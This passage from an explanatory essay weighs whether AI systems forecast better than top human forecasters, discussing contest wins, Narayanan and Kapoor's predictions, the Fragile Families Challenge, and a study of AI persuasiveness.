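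A single win is limited evidence that AI is better than the best human forecasters. Suppose 20 people and three AI systems are equally good, and better than everyone else. An AI system would then have a 3 in 23 chance, or 13%, of winning each season. Over five seasons, the chance of at least one AI win would be about 50%, even though no system is better than the best people. A win makes it likely that AI is among the strongest entrants, but average scores over several seasons would show whether it is better than the others.

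Winning also doesn't show how a system forecasts, because it might beat most individuals through speed and diligence rather than deeper simulation. A program can read the news at any hour and revise hundreds of forecasts within minutes, which few working people can do. If it can see the crowd's forecast, it can start from that and change it only when there is news.

### Are people already near the limit?

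In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider chess unusual because people play it far below the possible level. They think much of the error in forecasting is unavoidable and trained people have already removed most of the rest.

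The Fragile Families Challenge gives some support to this view. Researchers had followed thousands of American children from birth and collected a lot of data about their families. They gave other teams the data up to age nine and asked them to predict outcomes at age fifteen, including the children's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many teams used complex machine-learning methods, but the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with a handful of cues, and neither predicted individual lives well.

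If complex methods had found many useful patterns that the formula missed, they should have clearly outperformed it. They didn't, but the outcomes may still have been predictable from cues that nobody recorded, such as a teacher taking an interest in a child. A few thousand families are also very few examples for a method that has to choose among thousands of variables. Weather models, by contrast, draw on decades of dense measurements and on physical laws that are the same everywhere.

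The Metaculus Cup result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but doesn't settle it. Their prediction was about teams with tools, and the Cup is a contest among individuals, which is an easier test for AI. They also didn't say how large a difference would be "meaningful". A fair test would fix that margin in advance and give an AI system and a team of superforecasters the same questions, information and deadlines.

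Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has fared worse. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't against a person's interests, at least not in the way that handing over a password is. The study therefore contradicts their broad claim that people are near the limit of persuasion, but bears only indirectly on their narrower claim about persuading people to act against their self-interest.

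Persuasion may also be too different from forecasting for the two to be grouped together. Once a forecaster has found all the available evidence about an election, working harder won't reduce the remaining uncertainty. A persuader can see how the other person responds and try a different argument, much as a chess player adjusts to each reply. We can therefore infer little about the limit on one task from the limit on the other.
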